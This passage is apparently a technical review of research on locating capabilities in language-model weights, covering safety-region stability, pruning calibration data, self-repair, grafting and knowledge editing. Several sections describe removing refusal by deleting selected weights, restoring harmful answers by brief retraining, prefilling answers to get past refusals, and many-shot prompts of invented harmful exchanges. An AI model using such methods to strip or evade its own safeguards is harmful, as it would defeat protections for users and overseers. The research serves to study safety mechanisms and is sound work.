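Orgad and colleagues found an apparently similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. Their method and Wei and colleagues' method both removed refusal, and the sets of weights the two methods selected overlapped by 0.02%. One set was about 2,600 times as large as the other, so their Jaccard index could be at most about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If the 0.02% is a Jaccard index, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

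Counting shared features can also hide a connection between two groups. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared the features most associated with safety to those most associated with the language of the text in three models. In a Gemma model, the two groups had no features in common, but their directions had average cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. For Hindi in a Qwen model, the Jaccard index was only 0.09, while the cosine was 0.57.

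Researchers can test for shared function more directly by running one task's circuit on another task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) runs the model on an example of task A, keeping the normal activations on the connections in task B's circuit and replacing those on all other connections with activations from an altered version of the example. It then measures how much of the normal behaviour on task A remains, and divides this by the result for task A's own circuit.

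*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) made a similar comparison across several tasks and found that circuits for different tasks often had a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.15 for their connections, but most were nearly useless on each other's tasks. Modest overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one circuit can perform another's task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) explains that when a circuit does well on another task, this may be partly because it leaves out components that normally hinder that task. It can therefore match the model's performance without including everything that affects that performance.

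## Does the answer depend on the data?

A search for a capability's region usually relies on a few hundred examples. If a different few hundred led to different weights, the result would depend on the examples as much as on the model. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, a 2026 paper by Li, Su and colleagues, tests whether this happens for safety.

### Three criteria for a safety region

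Li and colleagues argue that a safety region should meet three criteria:

- reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests
- locality: changing it leaves the model's other abilities intact
- convergent identifiability: different sets of safety examples lead to the same region.

Earlier studies had partly tested reliability and locality, but not convergence. Wei and colleagues sampled their examples several times but didn't compare the resulting regions, and the other methods in the comparison had each used a single dataset. The four methods look for regions made of very different units.

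| Method | Unit | How it chooses the region | Examples per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP and Wanda | Weight | Highest scores on refusals of harmful requests | 128 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a matrix | Removing it strongly changes the model's internal vectors for every harmful request in the dataset | 200 |
| NLSR | Weight in a trained low-rank change | Largest entries of a change that makes the model safer | 2,000 |
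| SafeLayer | Run of neighbouring layers | Scaling the layers changes how often the model refuses | 100, then 731 |

For each of the first three methods, Li and colleagues compared the regions identified using each of ten datasets. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection of harmful questions and answers. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

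The measure is the Jaccard index for ten sets. It divides the number of parts in all ten regions by the number in at least one. The second column below shows the same measure after subtracting the parts that ranked high for ordinary instructions. The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover different thresholds.

| Method and model | Overlap of ten regions | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
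| Wanda, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods find patterns specific to a dataset, and that safety may have no well-defined region.

The very low figure for NLSR may come from how the method selects entries rather than from the data. NLSR trains a change BA, the product of two thin matrices, and picks out the largest entries of A and B. Rotating A and undoing the rotation in B leaves the product unchanged, so two training runs could produce the same change but have different large entries in A and B.

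### What an overlap of 0.29 means

The ten regions could have much more than 29% of their weights in common even though their overlap is 0.29, because a weight counts as unshared if even one region lacks it.

Suppose every region has size 1, and a part of size c is common to all ten. Each region then has 1 − c left over. If the leftovers coincide as far as possible, the ten regions together are only slightly larger than 1. If the leftovers don't coincide at all, the total is

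c + 10(1 − c) = 10 − 9c

The overlap is c divided by the total. With a total of 1, an overlap of 0.29 means that c = 0.29. With a total of 10 − 9c, it means that

c / (10 − 9c) = 0.29, so c = 2.9 / 3.61 ≈ 0.80

Between 31% and about 80% of each region is therefore common to all ten. The lower limit holds because a weight outside the common part can be in at most nine regions. If c is the fraction of each region that is common to all ten, the regions together must cover at least (10 − c)/9 times the size of one region. The same calculation gives these limits for the other results in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

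| Regions | Overlap of all ten | Share of each region common to all ten |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% | 0.29 | 31–80% |
| SNIP, top 9% | 0.42 | 45–88% |
| Wanda, top 1% | 0.57 | 60–93% |
| Wanda, top 9% | 0.72 | 74–96% |

Pairs of regions from different datasets must also be quite similar. If ten regions of equal size have an overlap of 0.29, two of them share, on average, at least two-thirds of their weights. Ten random sets of 1% of the weights would have almost none in common.

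The weights that matter only for safety are less stable. If the regions are still about equal in size after the weights shared with general ability are subtracted, an overlap of 0.17 means that 19% to 67% of each region is common to all ten. The drop from 0.29 suggests that the subtracted weights were the more stable part of each region. This is a problem for claims about separability, because researchers delete the remaining weights when they want to remove safety and spare everything else.

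High overlap is not a sign of accuracy either. Ranking weights by size alone would give an overlap of 1, because it wouldn't use the data. Wanda is closer to this extreme than SNIP. Both multiply a weight's size by a number that depends on the examples, but Wanda's number is the norm of an input, which probably varies less between datasets than the gradient SNIP uses. Convergence therefore means little unless the region also meets the other two criteria.

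Li and colleagues describe their results as a test of consistency and say the results don't contradict the evidence that these methods work in particular settings. They compared which parts the methods selected, but not the effects of deleting those parts. A useful next experiment would be to delete only the weights common to all ten SNIP regions and see whether the model still refuses.

### Similar datasets lead to similar regions

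The overlap can appear to stabilize when the datasets are too similar. Li and colleagues used SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added the ten datasets one at a time. When they started with SafeNeuron's original dataset, the last addition reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, so the regions seemed to have nearly converged. When they added the original dataset last, it reduced the overlap by 23.7%.

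Both orders end at the same value, 0.19, because they compare the same ten regions. They differ before that because the other nine datasets come from one collection and are almost identical in meaning, so their regions agree with each other more than with the region from the original dataset. Someone using only those nine would have been too confident that the region was stable.

Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, the harms were cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. They measured how similar two datasets were in meaning by turning the requests into vectors with an OpenAI model and comparing the average vector of each dataset. More similar datasets tended to produce more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77.

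This evidence is limited because five datasets make only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them. The correlations for SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat were not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.10 to 0.13. SafeNeuron's regions correlated much less with meaning, at 0.12 to 0.28 across twelve kinds of harm.

### The layers that could not be found again

SafeLayer has two stages, and only the first held up. The first stage compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions, layer by layer. The vectors start to diverge in the middle layers, and Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with nine new sets of harmful questions.

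The next stage looks for the exact boundaries of the safety layers. It multiplies the weights in a run of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. It then extends the run one layer at a time. If scaling up the weights makes the model refuse more, the run should stop where refusals peak.

Li and colleagues did not have the original code for counting refusals, and they could not reproduce the published counts with their own. They then tried two other sets of questions. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, so there was no single boundary. The missing code may partly explain why their counts differed from the published ones, but not why the boundary moved when they changed only the questions. The middle layers may still matter for safety even without a sharp boundary.

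### One region or many?

The scoring method can change the answer even more than the data does. For example, Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using either of two sets of weights, chosen by different scoring methods, that overlapped by only 0.02%. Most of the larger set, which came from Wei and colleagues' method, was clearly unnecessary for the effect.

Deleting either set reduced the refusal rate by a similar amount, from 85% to 11% with the larger set and to 6% with the smaller one, but the side effects differed. In Llama, deleting the larger set raised perplexity from 6.8 to 8.0, compared with 7.0 for the smaller set, but did less damage to the model's explanations of why requests were harmful.

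In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, deleting the larger set damaged the explanations more. They scored 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 after deleting the smaller set. The explanations were often fluent but wrong. For example, one explanation was that a request for help with pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. The two sets therefore don't seem interchangeable, although they would have looked equivalent in a test that measured only refusal.

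A very small network is enough to show how different regions can have the same effect. Suppose its output is

y = w₁w₂x

Setting either w₁ or w₂ to zero makes the output zero, so the two weights are non-overlapping regions, and removing either one destroys the capability. The weights also have identical SNIP scores, because multiplying either weight by its gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to y, times w₁w₂x. In a large network, two weights like these would have slightly different scores because each also affects other calculations. If only one scored above the threshold, a small change in the examples could change which one it was.

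A capability that involves several steps could have many such regions, one for each step. If so, different datasets might lead to different regions even though the mechanism is the same, and convergence would be too strict a test of whether a mechanism exists. Li and colleagues raise the related possibilities that safety depends on different parts of the network for different inputs, that the region has a blurred boundary, or that other parts take over when someone freezes it.

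A more practical test is to choose the weights with one dataset, delete them, and measure the effect on another. Orgad and colleagues did this across types of harm and found that most of the effect carried over. A set of weights can therefore be useful on new data even if other examples would have selected different weights. Claims about exactly which weights are responsible, or how many, are harder to defend.

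### What changes the scores

The best evidence on scoring data comes from work on compression, where researchers call it calibration data. These studies delete the lowest-ranked weights, usually at least half of the total, and measure which abilities remain.

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) tested nine models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT families, using 50 calibration sets of 128 passages each, drawn from five sources. One of the methods it tested was SparseGPT, which deletes weights and then adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output on the calibration text as close as possible to the original.

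Pruning with ten different samples from the same collection of web pages gave noticeably different results. After SparseGPT removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 61.7% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 66.4% to 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. RTE's scores are less stable because it has far fewer questions than the other tests. Averaged over all the tests, accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

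Wanda was less sensitive than SparseGPT to the source of the text. For LLaMA-7B, average accuracy ranged from 52.2% to 52.7% across the five sources with Wanda, and from 52.0% to 54.0% with SparseGPT. This makes sense because SparseGPT uses the text to adjust the remaining weights as well as to choose which to delete.

Using more examples does not always help. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compressed chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 16 to 256 examples. Most abilities improved little beyond 64 to 128 examples, though Llama did worse at maths when SparseGPT was used with fewer examples. Short passages also harmed maths. *NIRVANA* (2025), which introduces a method for pruning larger units, reports that adding examples sometimes made the pruned model worse. Orgad and colleagues' preference for 412 examples over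 128 may therefore not apply to other methods or capabilities.

The format of the examples matters too. In one study, He and colleagues prepared the same common-sense questions in three ways: alone, with answers, and with answers and written reasoning. The third version preserved abilities best. The safety studies differ in something more basic, the kind of text they use as examples of safety. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SNIP and Wanda used refusals, while SafeNeuron used harmful requests with no answers. Orgad and colleagues used harmful answers as the target data in their main experiments, and the scores worked much better without chat formatting.

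The subject of the calibration data has a particularly clear effect. The next table shows Llama-3-8B's scores after He and colleagues removed half its weights with SparseGPT, using different calibration data.

| Calibration data | Common sense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 41.9 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Common-sense questions | 45.2 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Maths questions | 39.6 | 23.6 | 14.2 |
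| Questions about code | 39.0 | 16.8 | 19.3 |

Calibration data that matched an ability preserved it best, but usually preserved the others somewhat less well. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B, and of both models with Wanda. The scores therefore reflect something specific to each subject, and Wikipedia is poor retain data for protecting maths or code.

Matching the calibration text to the language of the test is less dependable. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, pruned Llama-3 and Aya-23 models using calibration text in seven languages. After pruning with SparseGPT, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity on Arabic of 17.2 when calibrated with Arabic text and 34.4 when calibrated with English. But in tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge, calibrating in the language of the test gave the best result in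 only 26 of 50 comparisons. The words of a language and the ability to reason in it may depend on different weights, so a researcher who used perplexity to choose a region could miss the weights for reasoning.

Kurz and colleagues also compared the weights that SparseGPT deleted when it was calibrated on German, English or Chinese text. The overlap between languages was above 0.95 in the first layer's query, key and value matrices, but lower in the attention output matrices and in the last matrix of the feed-forward blocks, especially in the early layers. Changing the data evidently affects the ranking of weights much more in some parts of a model than in others.

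Researchers don't always have access to text like the model's training data. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) proposes having the model write its own calibration text. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on Llama-3.1-8B by removing 60% of its weights with SparseGPT. The pruned model kept 26% of its coding score when calibrated on its own text, 0.4% when calibrated on web text, and 52% when calibrated on an even mixture of general text, common-sense questions, code and maths.

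These effects may be smaller in studies that delete only a few weights. Xu and colleagues found that the mixture's overall advantage over web text was 18.8 points when they removed 60% of the weights but only 4.6 points when they removed 30%. However, this trend may not hold at 3%, because compression deletes the lowest-ranked weights while capability studies delete the highest-ranked. Christ and colleagues' maths results changed fairly little even when they scored the weights with a single problem, which suggests that some regions are much less sensitive to the data than others.

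### Counting refusals and grading answers

The test data and the measure can change the result even when the same weights are deleted. The simplest test of safety is to search the model's answers for phrases such as "I cannot". This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misclassifies two kinds of answer that pruned models often give. It counts gibberish as compliance, as it did in Wei and colleagues' tests, and it may count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes first and then helps.

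Keyword counts are imperfect even for intact models. A researcher on Li and colleagues' team read 100 responses from each of four models and labeled each response a refusal, an answer or unclear. The team compared these labels with those from keyword matching and GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.70 and 0.93 for keyword matching and between 0.88 and 0.98 for GPT-4.

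The problem is worse when a model is damaged. Orgad and colleagues tested pruned models with prompts that contained up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant helped with harmful requests. Counting refusal phrases misclassified broken or irrelevant replies as successful attacks. A classifier that looked for harmful content could be misled if a damaged model repeated material from the prompt. The researchers instead used StrongREJECT, which they also used for their other harm scores, because it accounts for specificity.

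StrongREJECT can make mistakes too. In one test, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned intact and pruned models on 30 harmful examples and supplied the start of a harmful answer. When asked for a poem about the positive aspects of the Holocaust, the intact Llama model wrote one and scored 0.36. The pruned model condemned the Holocaust but scored 0.47. Orgad and colleagues therefore also had another language model rate how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions. Reading a sample of the answers is still worthwhile, whichever automatic measure a study uses.

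### What a narrow set of tests can miss

Tests of general ability can similarly hide the effect of the choice of data. Xu and colleagues compared four sets of calibration data on two common-sense tests, and the pruned models' average accuracies differed by only 2.85 points. The choice of data mattered much more on tests of other abilities. The next table shows the percentage of its original score that Llama-3.1-8B kept after pruning with three of these sets. The general tests cover predicting the last word of a passage and answering trivia questions.

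| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 61 | 84 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Maths problems | 46 | 82 | 20 | 52 |
| Even mixture | 60 | 85 | 52 | 38 |

The collapse in coding didn't show up in scores on common-sense questions because they don't require code. A broader average can also hide damage if gains on one ability cancel losses on another. With Wanda, four calibration sets gave overall averages within 0.92 points of each other, even though scores for general ability and code each varied by about 7 points.

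Many capability studies use common-sense tests like these to check that the rest of a model still works. Good scores suggest that common sense is intact, but a study that claims to have removed only one capability should report results for the others separately. It should also test abilities close to the one it removed, as Orgad and colleagues did with their financial questions.

### Keeping the test examples separate

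Researchers should also use separate examples to choose weights and to measure the effect of deleting them. A model has billions of weights, and some will rank high because of a name or an unusual phrase in the scoring examples. Deleting those weights could lower performance on the scoring examples while leaving the capability intact, so testing on the same examples would make the weights look more important than they are.

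Splitting one dataset at random prevents direct reuse of examples, but the parts will still share topics and style. That similarity can easily make a region look stable, as the nine similar datasets in Li and colleagues' experiment show.

It is better to run the final test on data from a different source than the calibration data. Williams and Aletras kept their test data out of calibration. For calibration, Xu and colleagues used only the training portion of any dataset that also appeared in their main tests. They then ran further tests that shared no task with the calibration data, and the mixture kept its advantage. Bair and colleagues similarly used word problems to find heads, then tested those heads on plain sums.

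## Does removing a region show what it does?

Suppose a researcher deletes a region from a model, and the model's coding ability collapses on new examples while its other abilities survive. The deletion shows that the region is necessary for coding in the model's current state. It doesn't show that the region is sufficient, meaning that it can support coding by itself. It also doesn't show what the region contributes, since the region may only supply something that the coding computation needs elsewhere in the model.

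### Necessary and sufficient

The obvious test of sufficiency is to keep the region and delete everything else. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the heads for one task and deleted most of the others, and the models did poorly. Orgad and colleagues report that a model collapses if they keep only the weights for harmful answers. Both teams therefore claim only that their regions are necessary.

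These tests were unlikely to succeed, because a region of 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion can't process the question on its own. Subtracting the retain weights makes failure almost certain, because it removes from the region the weights that the capability shares with the model's other capabilities.

A part can also be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two heads can fetch the first number in a sum.

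Grafting is a fairer test of sufficiency because the rest of the network keeps working. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, took a model before and after fine-tuning, copied a few of the fine-tuned weights into the original, and tested whether the new skill came with them. For each weight,

grafted value = γ · fine-tuned value + (1 − γ) · original value

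where γ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. To find the region, they started with the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection by gradient descent to lower the loss on the task.

RoBERTa-base was fine-tuned on 13 tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Grafting at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.3%. On tasks that compare two sentences, the grafted model averaged 80.9% and the fine-tuned model 84.3%. The two models also gave the same answer on about 95% of single-sentence examples and 89% of two-sentence examples, so the graft seems to have transferred much the same skill.

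The 8,500 parameters were sufficient only in combination with what RoBERTa had already learned about language. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their original values, even a region with 90% of the parameters failed without retraining. Models fine-tuned with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, also had no small region that worked well unless the training penalised changes to the weights. Grafting requires a copy of the model from before it learned the skill, so it is easier to apply to fine-tuned skills than to skills learned during pretraining, such as coding or arithmetic.

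### Other explanations for a selective loss

A selective loss needs checking even as evidence that a region is necessary, because the target capability may simply be more fragile than the others, as arithmetic often seems to be. The best control is a double dissociation, in which removing one region impairs capability A but not B, and removing another impairs B but not A.

The deleted part may also control access to the capability, or carry out a step that several tasks share. Researchers can check for both problems by testing the capability another way. Orgad and colleagues did this with the pruned Llama model. They got around its refusals by supplying the first ten tokens of an explanation, and showed that it could still explain harm. A similar check on the head that Llama-3.2-1B seemed to need for hazardous knowledge would be to ask the questions in a different format.

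Zeroing a part may also do damage because later layers receive unusual inputs. To check this for an attention head, researchers can instead replace its output with its average, or make it attend equally to every token so far, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does. With equal attention, the head still passes on information from earlier tokens but can no longer select which ones matter. If all three interventions do similar damage, unusual inputs are unlikely to be the cause.

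For single weights, Orgad and colleagues' matched random deletion is reassuring, but they did not match the inputs that the weights multiply. High-scoring weights may have unusually active inputs, so deleting them could disturb the network more than deleting the matched random weights. Matching weights by Wanda score, which measures this disturbance, would be a stricter control.

### When other parts compensate

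The rest of a network can also partly make up for a deleted region. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a language model recalls facts and found that when one attention layer was deleted, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which had therefore not been trained to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes and tested the models on the full range of their training text. They found that self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for the deleted head, is imperfect and varies a great deal between prompts. Sometimes the network overcorrects, adding back more than the head originally contributed.

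One cause is the rescaling that models apply to the residual stream just before the output. Suppose the stream is (8, 6), its first entry supports the right answer, and the model rescales it to length one. Its length is 10, so the support is 8/10 = 0.8. If we delete a head that contributed (5, 2), the stream becomes (3, 4). At the old scale, the support would fall to 3/10 = 0.3. But the new stream has length 5, so the support is 3/5 = 0.6. The head contributed 0.5, but deleting it lowers the support by only 0.2.

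Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contribute to repair through what they call anti-erasure. These neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less of it when the head is removed.

Self-repair can make a part look unimportant, and it can also make a shared part look specific to one capability. If coding and arithmetic both use a head, and only coding has a backup for it, deleting the head will harm only arithmetic. Researchers can measure the head's direct contribution by holding the later layers and the final scale at their values from the intact run. They can test whether a capability has a backup by deleting the suspected backup as well.

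### Capabilities that come back

Deletion can stop a model from using knowledge without erasing it. Orgad and colleagues briefly retrained their pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, and this largely restored the ability to give harmful answers. The examples were too few to teach the models everything those answers required, so much of the knowledge must have survived the deletion. However, the recovery was incomplete, and some of the new answers were structured like harmful content but contained nothing usable.

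Zhang and colleagues also saw recovery after retraining when they deleted the core linguistic region they had identified. Because models can recover this way, deletion shows only that the model needed the deleted weights to perform the task at that moment. A small change may be enough for the model to perform the task another way.

Freezing a region, unlike removing it, tests whether protecting the region also protects the behaviour that depends on it. Wei and colleagues froze the highest-ranked safety weights in Llama-2-7B-chat and trained the rest on ordinary instructions. With very brief training, freezing about half of the weights lowered the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 53% to 34%. With somewhat longer training, the share was 94% whether or not they froze those weights, and freezing two-thirds lowered it only to 89%. They suggest that training creates new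 pathways around the original safety mechanism.

Other researchers report better results. According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), several studies, including 2025 papers by Li et al., Zheng et al. and Zhao et al., preserved safety by freezing critical parameters, but this limited how well the models could adapt. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* describes a method that freezes whole middle layers, which may block more of the alternative pathways than freezing scattered weights. Freezing every weight would preserve safety perfectly but teach the model nothing, so a fair comparison between methods has to measure how much each model learned.

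### When deleting heads improves a model

Deleting part of a network sometimes makes it better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such cases in three chat models with about 3 billion parameters each. They deleted each head on its own and shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most. They then tested all 175 combinations of one, two or three of those ten, chose the best, and measured the gains on examples not used in the search.

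| Accuracy before → after (%) | Arithmetic | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Code (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 70.4 → 83.5 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 50.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 60.4 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 78.7 → 81.3 | 71.6 → 73.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

SmolLM3 answered 131 more of the 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly and made 44% fewer errors, a gain much too large to be chance. It solved only 8 more of the 500 code problems, which could be luck. But all twelve changes are improvements, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how much the choice of heads depends on the examples used in the search.

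They also asked how training could produce a head whose removal improves the model's performance. To explain this, they used a very small attention model with three heads and two tasks. U, V and W are each randomly +1 or −1, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers.

| | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | (U, V, 0) | bV |
| Task B | (U, 0, W) | aU + cW |

Both tasks include U in the input, but task A should ignore it and task B needs it. The model's output works out as a weighted sum of the three inputs:

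output = w₀ · first input + w₁ · second input + w₂ · third input

Each of these weights is the sum of contributions from the three heads. Task A needs w₀ = 0 and task B needs w₀ = a. Because the two tasks count equally in training, the best compromise is w₀ = a/2. With a = 2, for example, w₀ is 1 and the average squared error is 1 on each task.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that if the initial weights are random and small enough, gradient descent puts almost all of each feature into a single head, even though this compromise could be spread over all three. A head's contribution to a feature is roughly the product of four numbers that start small, so it grows slowly at first and then faster as the numbers get larger. The head with the best start therefore reaches the target before the others have changed much, and the gradient that would have made them grow disappears.

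If U is the only feature in its head, deleting that head sets w₀ to zero. The error on task A then falls from 1 to 0, while the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. Each feature is equally likely to be in any of the three heads, so the chance that U's head contains neither V nor W is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

In this model, training has found the best possible compromise, so deleting the head increases the average error. The heads that hold back SmolLM3's arithmetic could likewise be useful for something else. Nguyen and colleagues' table can't show whether this is so, because it reports only the task for which they chose the heads. They say their theory offers one possible cause but doesn't identify the cause in real models. Conflicts like this may be milder in practice, because a real model can often use the prompt to distinguish the tasks, while the small one has to give U the same weight in both.

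### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for gains from pruning. The researchers studied TALE, a method that repeatedly deletes the layer whose removal most improves accuracy on a task and stops when no deletion helps. They found that TALE helps only on inputs unlike those the model was trained for.

TALE's clearest evidence comes from a small transformer trained to work out a straight line, y = ax + b, from a few points. In training, a and b were always between −1 and 1. On new lines from that range, TALE found no layer it could delete without making the model worse. On lines with a and b between −2 and 2, deleting layers reduced the average squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. The same deletions made the error on the original range about 1,500 times larger.

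The researchers then fine-tuned larger models on maths. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, no deletion improved on its 87.5% accuracy on a maths test, but deletions raised its score on MMLU from 36.7% to 44.1%. For a GPT-OSS model with 120 billion parameters, the MMLU score rose from 47% to 54%. The MMLU results are harder to interpret because the paper's text describes the test as the full MMLU, while its table labels it as MMLU's maths questions, which would not be very unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on maths.

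They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce internal vectors with unusual lengths and distances between them, and that some layers amplify the distortion. Deleting those layers brings the vectors closer to their usual pattern. In the small transformer, pruning reduced distances that had been too large and increased those that had been too small, so it did not simply shrink every vector.

The two explanations are compatible, and the fine-tuning results don't distinguish between them. A model trained mainly on maths should have little conflict between tasks, so both explanations predict that deletion won't help it with familiar maths problems. A better test would be to train a model on two conflicting tasks and then try deleting heads on familiar examples of each. Nguyen and colleagues' theory predicts that deleting a head can still help with one of the tasks, while the *TAPIOCA* result suggests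 that it won't.

### Locating a capability and changing it

If a region contains a capability, it should be a good place to change that capability. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which disrupts the subject of a sentence and then restores the internal vectors at a few layers. For example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the location of the Space Needle, but 0.001 after they added noise to the name. If restoring certain layers brings the probability back, those layers carry information about the fact.

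They then used a method called ROME to make a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix so that the model would give a false answer. They repeated this at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same layer and fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The edits worked well even in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

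ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, so its success varied too little for tracing to explain much. But even across other editing methods and aims, including erasing facts, where success varied more, tracing explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation. The main result also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting internal vectors to zero. They suggest that because information builds up gradually over the layers, a change in one layer can override what several others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene.

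Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama model. They used probing to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often did nothing. But when they trained the edits to work as well as possible, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tested 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked equally well, and none of the five had scored well in probing.

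This objection is more serious for trained edits than for deletions, because deletions can't add anything new. Wang and Veitch's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that a successful trained edit shows where a capability is, but a well-controlled deletion is still evidence of its location.

In ordinary models, nobody knows where a fact is stored, so it is hard to tell whether an edit failed because it targeted the wrong location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the locations themselves. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let the training on each group of people change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing knowledge suppressed the details but mostly missed the right weights, and the details could resurface. Even a simple method removed them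 much more reliably when it was given the correct location.

Knowing where information is stored doesn't always show which weights to change, though. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also planted information at a known location. It could identify that location accurately, but doing so did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights depended on the type of information and the removal method. In a model that handles both images and text, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) got good results by changing only the feed-forward layers that tracing ranked highest. Changing random layers removed the target knowledge only by destroying other knowledge too. Tracing also pointed strongly to the attention layers, but changing those had little effect.

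Skills may be harder to target than facts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that the circuits for skills that rely on attention change drastically during further training, so a region located beforehand may no longer be the right one to edit. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localised edits with ordinary fine-tuning for teaching AI agents from human corrections. Fine-tuning passed every test in nine of ten runs outside the Qwen family, and localised editing usually did no better. But in all three Qwen runs, fine-tuning failed and made the agents ask fewer of the clarifying questions they should have asked.

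## Can networks be trained to separate more cleanly?

How cleanly deleting parts of a finished network removes a capability depends on how training happened to arrange them. Researchers can change the training so that the capability ends up in parts that are easy to remove.

### Tasks built from other tasks

Michaud and colleagues studied how skills separate in very small networks, using an artificial task in which they knew which skills depended on which. The input is a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits are control bits, and each control bit has its own group of task bits. If one control bit is on, the network must output 1 if the sum of the task bits in its group is odd and 0 if it is even. If several control bits are on, the network must use the sum across all their groups.

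Suppose three control bits are on and their groups contain 101, 100 and 011. The groups sum to 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 5, which is odd, so the answer is 1. A network that can already do the three simple tasks only needs to combine their answers (0, 1 and 0), which also gives 1.

The shortcut makes a large difference to learning. In a version with four groups of four bits, none of 40 networks learned the composite task when trained only on examples of it, even after 2 billion examples, but 27 of 40 learned it when training also included the simple tasks. Training on narrow data is therefore not always a practical way to get a narrow network, and pruning a broad one is an alternative. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that many real skills don't need such broad training.

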